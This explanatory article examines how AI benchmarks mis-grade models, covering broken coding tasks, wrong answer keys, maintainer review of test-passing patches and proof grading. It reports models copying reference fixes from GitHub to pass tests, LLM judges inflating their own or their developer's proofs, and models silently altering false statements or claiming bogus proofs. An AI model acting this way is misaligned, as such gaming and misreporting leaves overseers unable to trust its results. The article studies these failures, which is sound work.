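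These counts depend on reviewers' opinions about what an agent could reasonably infer. There is more direct evidence from the later repair of the benchmark, when Dan and colleagues changed some instructions but not the hidden tests. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. Agents were instructed to use the name of an application's folder if the application's own name was unreadable, so some reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No agent had passed this task. After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems tried on it passed.

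The team examined 27 such repairs. Before the repairs, every agent had failed 18 of the tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. More detailed instructions can also make a task easier, so the team gave each revised version to an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or fix, and kept the revision only if the engineer's solution passed.

Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, though not all of these had necessarily been giving wrong verdicts. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to stop unrelated tests from running. Unstated requirements were the main problem in 141 tasks, about 19% of the benchmark.

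Strict tests are common in other collections built from pull requests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. Two AI systems, one based on Claude and one on GPT, had to produce an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. They did so for 1,091 tasks (48%), and both systems upheld the verdict for 963 of those. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative, but only the AI systems judged whether the alternative was reasonable.

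When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro, it named no replacement and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Such benchmarks may help, but they won't remove the problem. DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch, and Yao and colleagues still found underspecified prompts in 29 of its 113 tasks. They counted a prompt as underspecified if it omitted a requirement and most of the models that had passed the task ignored that requirement.

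### Passes on broken tasks

The top score on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scale AI, the company that developed the benchmark, recorded the first score with GPT-5. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes, more than the number of tasks that remained after either review.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
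| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Minimum passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Minimum share of broken tasks passed | 28% | 42% |

The minimum assumes that the model passed every remaining task. If it passed only 90% of the 482 tasks that the engineers did not judge broken, about 153 of its passes were on broken tasks.

Some of these passes may be false positives from low-coverage tests, but low coverage can't explain them all. In the agent-assisted review, it was the main flaw in about 30 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 26 of its passes were on tasks with other flaws. By the engineers' count, the minimum is about 36.

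The model may also have guessed the unstated requirement. A strict test that rejects some correct solutions still accepts one that matches the developer's choices, and a good programmer can often predict those choices from the surrounding code. Passing by predicting them is good evidence of skill, and if an agent could do it reliably, the reviewers were arguably wrong to call the task broken.

The model may also have had access to the answer, either by remembering a fix from training or by looking it up online. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. A copied fix contains every unstated name and format, so it passes a strict test as easily as a fair one. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro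 from its coding index in June because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

The total score doesn't show how many passes came about in each way, but it does limit how much of the improvement the broken tasks could explain. The first score was about 170 passes, so the gain was about 417. At most 249 of those could have come from the tasks that the engineers judged broken. That leaves at least 168 additional passes on the other 482 tasks, a rise of at least 35 percentage points. Copying, memory and differences in how testers ran the models could also have contributed to that rise.

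### Wrong answer keys

Multiple-choice tests have a much simpler grader, a list of correct answers, but the list can contain mistakes. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) presents MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts rechecked, and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. These errors include unclear wording and wrong answers in the key, such as C where the original source gave B.

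If the answer key for a question is wrong, a model loses credit for choosing the right answer and gets credit for choosing the wrong answer listed in the key.

In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between models to find wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63, and Yue and Vance identified the other 29.

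The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the remaining two, none of the choices was fully correct, and in the other, experts preferred a different answer.

One question was what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer in the key was that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the standard textbook result. If the system costs $500, consumer spending rises by $500 and net exports fall by $500, so the two changes cancel out in GDP.

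### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement among 12 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 12 people working separately, because models learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this with three models on MMStar, a set of questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% if their answers had been paired at random.

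Whether agreement points to a wrong key depends on how often models agree on a wrong answer when the key is right. Let $w$ be the share of keys that are wrong. Let $a$ be the chance that all the models agree on an answer other than the key's when the key is wrong, and $b$ the chance that they do so when the key is right. The odds that a disputed key is wrong are then

$$\frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

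In the MMLU study, $b$ was at most about 0.1%, since no more than six of over 5,000 correct keys drew unanimous opposition. It can be much larger on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical benchmarks on which eight AI candidates answered every question. On MedQA, all eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong, so about 8% of all questions drew a unanimous wrong answer. On MedXpertQA, which is much harder, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. These rates assume that the benchmarks' keys are correct, so wrong keys may account for some of the apparent errors.

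Suppose that 3% of keys are wrong and $a$ is 0.4. About 93% of the disputed keys are wrong if $b$ is 0.1%, but only about 13% are if $b$ is 8%. Unanimous disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a key, but on hard questions it isn't enough to justify changing one.

*From Small to Large* (2026) shows how hard it can be to settle such cases without experts. Twelve models missed the same 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the answer keys and judged 65 of the 107 wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinicians checked its verdicts, and it may make the same mistakes as the other models.

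Model agreement also misses many errors in answer keys. EconoTimes reports that Yue and Vance's questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the 12 models' answers unanimously differed from only 34 of the old keys. The method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. If it missed the same proportion of previously unknown errors, the 5,406 questions would contain about 158 wrong keys, or 2.9%.

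Correcting such mistakes can change scores considerably on a hard benchmark. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, and retested eight models. Their accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or answer had been faulty. On easier tests, a few errors can matter because the top models get nearly everything else right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that correcting faulty questions moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

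Strong models helped expose faults in coding tests in a similar way. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and scaffold on every SWE-Bench Pro task and had an LLM judge decide whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This flagged 39 tasks that had looked sound when another AI agent and a human auditor compared the instructions with the tests. But a search that starts from failures finds mostly false fails. It misses any task that every model passes because the tests are too weak, so such audits tend to correct scores upwards.

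## Passing the tests versus being accepted by the maintainers

The maintainers of an open-source project review each pull request and decide whether to merge it into the main code. Because they have to look after the code for years, they may turn down a patch that fixes the issue but is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests don't check for either problem.

In March, METR (2026) published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (PRs are pull requests), for which maintainers reviewed AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. SWE-ABS had tested more strictly for what the benchmark already required, a working fix, while METR examined whether maintainers would merge the patches.

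### How the maintainers judged the patches

METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which covers 12 projects. The patches came from runs that the research group Epoch AI had already done with five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

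The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human patches taken from the benchmark's reference solutions. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 AI patches that had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed them and served as a separate check.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The reviewer either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and rated the patch's progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%. METR told the reviewers that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

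Hiding the source matters because many reviewers trust AI code less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked practitioners how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed the automated checks without asking for more explanation. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents gave a lower rating when an AI had written the change and 21 gave a higher one. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers flagged or closed pull requests they considered AI slop for reasons ranging from failed builds to "looks AI to me". METR's reviewers could still have guessed the source from the style of the code, or recognised a human patch that was already in their project.

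### Correcting for noisy reviewers

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of this human baseline. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores don't need this correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

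On average, the models' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23%, or a little over 33% after the correction. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that passed the tests, or about 42% after the correction. METR summarises this as "roughly half".

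The correction depends on assumptions about the reviewers. Let $q$ be the share of a model's patches that deserve acceptance, $s$ the chance that a reviewer accepts a patch that deserves it, and $f$ the chance that a reviewer accepts one that doesn't. The acceptance rate is then

$$a = qs + (1 - q)f.$$

Dividing $a$ by 0.68 gives $q$ only if $s = 0.68$ and $f = 0$. This assumes that every human patch deserved acceptance, that reviewers wrongly reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch.

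The last assumption is doubtful. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches by coding agents that had tried to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the main workload slower. If METR's reviewers accepted 10% of the patches they should have rejected, the model with 34% accepted would have a true rate of about 41% instead of 50%.

The value of $s$ is uncertain too. If a project's standards have risen since it merged the human patches, some of the rejections of those patches were correct by today's standards. The corrected score would still compare a model with the humans who wrote the original fixes, but it would no longer estimate how many patches deserve acceptance. If reviewers accepted some of the human patches because they recognised them, 68% is too high and the corrected scores are too low.

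The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 47 patches. Its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 55% and 80%, which would put the corrected gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

The progress ratings suggest that reviewers' disagreements with the original decisions were often small. Reviewers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR therefore tried a looser rule that passes any patch rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of it came from patches that reviewers had rejected but considered nearly ready.

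METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. Under that rule, the maintainers' score before the correction can't exceed the test score. The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, served as a check on this assumption. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues. If the same share of all failed patches (3.7%) were acceptable, the maintainers' uncorrected average would rise by less than two points.

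This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which found many unfair tests. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, and a patch can fail an unfair test and also be unacceptable for other reasons. METR's 31 patches weren't a random sample either, so they are weak evidence that false fails are rare.

### Wrong code and unwanted code

The reviewers' reasons for rejection fall into three main groups, which have different implications for the benchmark.

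| Main reason | What the reviewer found | What it implies about the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | A false pass |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages something else in the project | A false pass |
| Code quality | The patch is verbose, or doesn't follow the project's standards | The fix may work, but the maintainers also require something the tests don't measure |

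Rejections in the first two groups were for the kind of error that SWE-ABS and the other regrades looked for, and better tests could in principle catch these errors. However, METR's reviewers reached their verdicts by reading the code, and nobody confirmed each bug with a failing test.

A rejection for code quality doesn't show that the test result was wrong, because maintainers would turn down some working patches even if a benchmark identified perfectly which patches work. The categories of rejection overlap somewhat, since each rejection is classified by its main reason and a patch with a bug may also be badly written.

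The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Reviewers accepted few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although many more of its patches passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

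A reader who saw only acceptance rates would have missed most of the progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and one who saw only test scores would have missed most of the difference in quality between GPT-5 and its rivals.

### What METR does and doesn't conclude

METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompts and more effort to elicit good performance from the agents would probably resolve many of the quality problems. The 68% for human patches is therefore a baseline for the reviewers' decisions, and METR warns against treating it as a fair comparison between humans and models.

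The reviews also differed from real ones. Reviewers were working with old versions of the projects, so they didn't have the usual automated checks of tests and formatting and had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed an automated grader. They might have missed bugs that running the tests would have shown, or been stricter about things they couldn't check. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches because a real maintainer would often insist on tests.

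The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's.

METR also converted both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
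| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough. SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for how long its tasks take, and few of the tasks are very short or very long, so METR had to extrapolate. METR treats only the large difference in level as a firm result.

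The evidence on the trend is much weaker. Corrected acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. The study therefore doesn't establish whether models are improving faster at passing tests than at writing code that maintainers want.

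### METR's smaller study from 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had compared test results with human review on a much smaller scale. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 15 tasks from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing library Hypothesis, both large open-source projects. The 18 tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, excluding those in which it had found the human solution online.

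METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
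| Other code-quality problems | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

(Two of the tasks didn't require documentation.)

Patches that passed the tests were more likely to have a working core function than those that failed, but about as likely to have the other problems. One patch added a function that extracts part of a text without splitting characters such as family emoji, which a computer stores as several symbols. METR judged that it did the same job as the human version. But it was longer, added redundant checks on its inputs, didn't use a counting function that the library already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make it ready to merge.

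METR estimated that the four patches that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such a task. An agent that leaves 26 minutes of work may still be worth using, even though its patch counts as a failure under an all-or-nothing verdict. These estimates are rough guesses, and the project's maintainers might have needed more or less time.

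Four patches are too few to establish an acceptance rate. If reviewers would accept 40% of passing patches, close to the uncorrected rate in the 2026 study, they would still reject four in a row about 13% of the time. The earlier study was also harsher. Its human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, and a patch had to avoid all five problems in the table. Missing tests alone don't explain the result, because every reviewed patch had at least three of the five problems, and so at least two besides missing tests.

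In the 2026 study, maintainers reviewed the patches instead of METR's staff, without knowing where the patches came from. The study also added a human baseline. Without one, nobody could tell how many of the 2025 patches a second reviewer would have accepted.

### Merge standards applied to newer models

As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the maintainer study with newer models. The nearest thing is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, for which maintainers wrote down in advance what a patch must do to be mergeable. A patch that fails any of the criteria classed as "blockers" scores zero. If a patch passes them all, its score also depends on lesser matters such as style and readability.

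One task, from a C++ project, was to send every warning message through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The user currently sees the same text either way, so a test that compares the printed output would accept the patch. But if a developer later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the second will still appear on the screen. This makes it a blocker under the maintainer's criteria.

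| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8's score |
|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% |
| Hardest 100 | 34.3% |
| All 150 | 51.8% |

These scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, so the model could often meet maintainers' written standards on easier tasks. The scores can't be used to tell whether the gap METR reported has narrowed, because the tasks differ from METR's and the published scores don't separate working patches that fail on quality from patches that don't work.

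The grading also differs. Automated tests and checks apply some of the criteria and an LLM judge applies others, without a maintainer reading the patches. The result therefore depends on how well the written criteria and the judge reproduce a maintainer's decision. Cognition has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that consulted a source containing the solution, and the public leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

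The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the METR study's researchers, expects newer models to close even a tenfold gap soon because, he argues, AI capabilities double every three to six months. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions would need to grow about sixfold to match the 50 minutes measured by the tests, which would take roughly 8 to 16 months at that pace. But the test-based horizon would also grow in that time, so the gap would close only if acceptance improved faster than test results.

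## Mathematics graded by final answer, by written proof and by formal checker

A correct answer in mathematics can come with an argument that an expert would reject, just as a maintainer might reject a patch that passes its tests. Testers grade AI mathematics by comparing the final answer with a key, by having a person or an LLM judge read a written proof, or by having a program check a proof written in a formal language. The same model can score nearly perfectly under one method and poorly under another.

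### What each grader can miss

Suppose a test asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and a student strikes out the 6 in both numbers to get 1/4. The answer matches the key, so it gets full credit. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong.

Language models make more sophisticated versions of this mistake. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on new mathematical problems. One problem concerned networks of one-way links in which no point has more than four links. It asked for the smallest fraction of points whose removal is always enough to break every loop. To prove that the answer is 3/7, a model must give a network that needs 3/7 and show that no network needs more. Only 10.4% of attempts gave 3/7, and grading by final answer would mark all of these correct. They all had the right network, but none correctly proved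 that no network needs more, and one model cited an article that doesn't exist.

A judge who reads the whole proof can catch such a gap, but can also miss it. One missing step can invalidate pages of correct algebra, and a reader can easily pass over a phrase like "the other cases are similar".

A formal checker doesn't depend on anyone noticing. In Lean, the best-known one, an author writes both the statement and the proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms. Lean does not check that the statement says what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Someone who forgot the word "positive" could "disprove" it in a few lines:

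```
theorem fermat_is_false :
    ∃ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 ∧ x^n + y^n = z^n :=
  ⟨0, 1, 1, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

The last line supplies 0, 1 and 1 as the numbers and 3 as the exponent, and $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ is true. The proof is valid, but the statement mistakenly allows zero, because ℕ, Lean's symbol for the natural numbers, includes it.

### Right answers and wrong proofs in 2025

By early 2025, leading models matched top human contestants on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. High scorers can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave models the six new USAMO problems within hours of their release in March 2025.

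Each model tried all six problems four times. Two experts marked each solution out of seven, so a perfect total was 42. The researchers later added newer models. Seven of the final 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of those seven models' 168 attempts received full marks. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest scored highest, at 30%.

Some of the errors looked like habits from tests that grade only the final answer. Models checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which is often enough to find a numerical answer but is not a proof. Many also boxed a final answer when the problem didn't ask for one. In a problem whose solution was "all even numbers", the model QwQ worked out that every even number qualified but boxed only 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a model for an easily extracted final answer.

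They also tried LLM judges, which received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded proof. The table shows average totals out of 42 for five of the 11 models.

| Author of the proofs | Human judges | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Claude 3.7 | Judge: o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
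| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

When o3-mini graded its own proofs, it gave them about 22 times the mark that human judges did. It also gave QwQ the highest total of all 11 models, although the human judges had put QwQ near the bottom. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human ones, but it favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer.

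USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the contrast between scores on the two doesn't isolate the effect of the grader. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, June 2025) kept the problems the same. The study collected 5,062 proofs by six models and had 13 experienced judges mark each one correct or incorrect. For 112 problems from answer-only contests, the study checked the reasoning in responses that had the right final answer.

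Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy when graded only on final answers. When the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. If those drops are in percentage points, as seems likely from the numbers, o3's accuracy on final answers alone was just under 90%, and about a third of its correct answers lacked a valid proof.

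Human judges make mistakes too. Two people marked about a tenth of the corpus independently, and they agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each judge is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate may be higher, because most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, and an expert is more likely to miss a subtle gap that another expert has missed.

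The corpus also includes problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, for comparison with formal proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs for almost 83% of the problems tested. The best openly available formal system, a different model, solved fewer than 19% of a larger set of Putnam problems in Lean. Much of that gap probably comes from the difficulty of writing Lean code. A model that can write a proof in ordinary language but not in Lean fails the formal test, so a low formal score is weak evidence that a model is bad at mathematics.

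### How far the gap has closed

Answer-only contests can no longer separate the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and MathArena has retired both as active tests. The best models now do about as well on olympiad proofs. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and its predecessor GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. (GPT-5.5 came out in April, after the problems were public, so some exposure in training is possible.)

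Other models current in early 2026 still did much worse on proofs. The table's answer-only column averages the two contests above with harder sets of contest problems. The other columns give marks for USAMO 2026, first after human review and then from each LLM judge working alone.

| Model | Answer-only contests | Proofs, after human review | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
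|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on final answers and more than 20 points behind it on proofs.

The Gemini and Claude judges made larger errors when the proofs were worse. All three judges were within a point of the human mark for GPT-5.4's proofs, which contained few errors to overlook. For Claude Opus 4.6's proofs, the Gemini judge's mark was 19 points too high and the Claude judge's was 12 points too high. The GPT-5.4 judge matched the human marks for both of the other models. Testing the judges on mostly correct proofs would not have shown these differences.

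The human marks were not fully independent of the LLM judges. MathArena's reviewers read every solution, but they could see the judges' explanations. Solutions to two geometry problems contained pages of algebra, and for those the reviewers assumed that the judges had between them found every relevant flaw, so a gap that all three judges missed would not have lowered the human mark. Rubrics also mattered more than the team had expected. LLM-written marking schemes needed heavy revision, and small flaws in their wording were a major source of disagreement between the judges and the reviewers.

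Official contest graders give a more independent check. The jury of the 2025 Putnam gave 86% to a DeepSeek model running in a scaffold that checks its own proofs, enough to place it among the top three human contestants. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The official graders gave full marks for four problems and one point for each of the other two. Two separate sets of LLM judges had credited those two proofs.

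### Research problems and expert referees

Olympiad graders work from known solutions and detailed marking schemes. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems closer to research. Its contributors supply problems from their own work that they have solved but not published. The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial without official grades.

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten problems themselves, with no human help during the runs. Two or three expert referees reviewed each of the 39 solutions as if for a journal, without being told which system had written it. Each solution received one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The top two counted as passes. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

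The best single system was ProofCouncil, which consults models from several companies. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives its score as six or seven out of ten, because some proofs were on the border of "minor revisions". That grade is for proofs whose errors are easy to correct, so two referees can find the same gap and disagree about how much work it would take to fix. A solution could also need minor revisions for either mathematical errors or inadequate citations, according to a chart published by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

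The developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports six passes and two rejections. The system submitted nothing on problem 6 because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out, so that failure is not evidence about its mathematical ability. The paper's breakdown leaves out problem 10, so any seventh pass probably came from that problem.

Even a firm count would be a rough measure, because six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The problems were also unusually hard for AI by design, so the score does not estimate how many research problems AI can solve. Before the main test, the contributors tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten.

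The referees' reports show why such proofs are slow to grade. AI solutions often proved the routine parts in careful detail but rushed the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. On problem 2, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar question. Several solutions reused the author's terms and labels without citing the paper. A formal checker would not flag the missing citation, because it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

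The third batch, from October 2026, had higher scores. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine out of ten for ProofCouncil and seven for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the rise from six or seven to nine isn't a clean measure of progress. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. In the third batch, a wrong proof, which wastes a referee's time, could receive a negative mark, while a blank submission or an honest partial result received zero for correctness.

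### Asking for proofs of false statements

Models used to rarely admit that they couldn't solve a problem. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus included such an admission, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Ordinary scoring doesn't reveal this because it counts both a confident wrong proof and an honest "I don't know" as failures.

MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark asks models to prove statements that recent papers show to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the LLM judge only has to classify the model's response, without following the mathematics.

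One early question concerned Lights Out, a game with a lit bulb at each point of a network. Pressing a point switches its bulb and those of its neighbours. A research paper describes the networks in which pressing every point is the only way to turn all the lights off. Every point must have an even number of neighbours, and the network must have an odd number of matchings, which are sets of links that share no points. BrokenArXiv changed "matchings" to "perfect matchings", which must include every point.

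Four bulbs in a square disprove the altered version. Pressing all four bulbs toggles each one three times, so they all go off, and no other combination works. But a square has an even number of perfect matchings, two, one for each pair of opposite sides. Most models found this counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in three of its four attempts. In one it gave a supposed proof of the false statement, and in the other two it changed the statement without noting the change.

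As models improved, such alterations became too easy to spot. Since August 2026 the benchmark has used claims that people had actually made, such as conjectures that a new paper disproves. The judge now gives each response up to three points:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Claims to prove the false statement | 0 |
| Changes the statement without saying so | 1 |
| Admits a change, an incomplete proof or an inability to prove it | 2 |
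| Says that the statement is false | 3 |

A model that always gave up would score 66.7%, which matters when comparing GPT-6.1 Sol, the top model in MathArena's overall ranking, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. The table also includes ArXivMath, where models give final answers to questions from new papers, and ArXivLean, where they write Lean proofs of new results.

| Benchmark (2026) | GPT-6.1 Sol | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
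|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath, August | 96.5% | 64.9% |
| ArXivMath, September | 91.5% | 64.2% |
| ArXivMath, October | 90.4% | 45.7% |
| BrokenArXiv, August | 86.3% | 64.3% |
| BrokenArXiv, September | 82.7% | 63.5% |
| BrokenArXiv, October | 80.2% | 58.0% |
| ArXivLean, September | 35.8% | 17.0% |

In all three months Kimi scored below the 66.7% that a model would get by always giving up, though each month's margin of error includes that score. An average under two points means that some of its responses claimed a false proof or changed the statement without saying so. In August, Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, and it presented all of its wrong ArXivMath answers as guesses.

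Sol's 82.7% in September doesn't mean that it recognised 82.7% of the false statements. MathArena also gave it the corresponding true statements, which provides a useful control:

| Sol's response | False statements (106 attempts) | True statements (106 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Says the statement is false | 55 | 2 |
| Admits an incomplete proof | 49 | 34 |
| Claims a full proof | 2 | 70 |

Sol identified 52% of the false statements as false and earned the rest of its score by reporting that it had no proof. Without the control, a model that called everything false would look perfect, but Sol rarely rejected a true statement. All four of its errors about truth came from one question, on which it relied on a theorem published in 1996 that the new paper had refuted. The control doesn't show that the 70 claimed proofs were correct, and nobody reported checking them.

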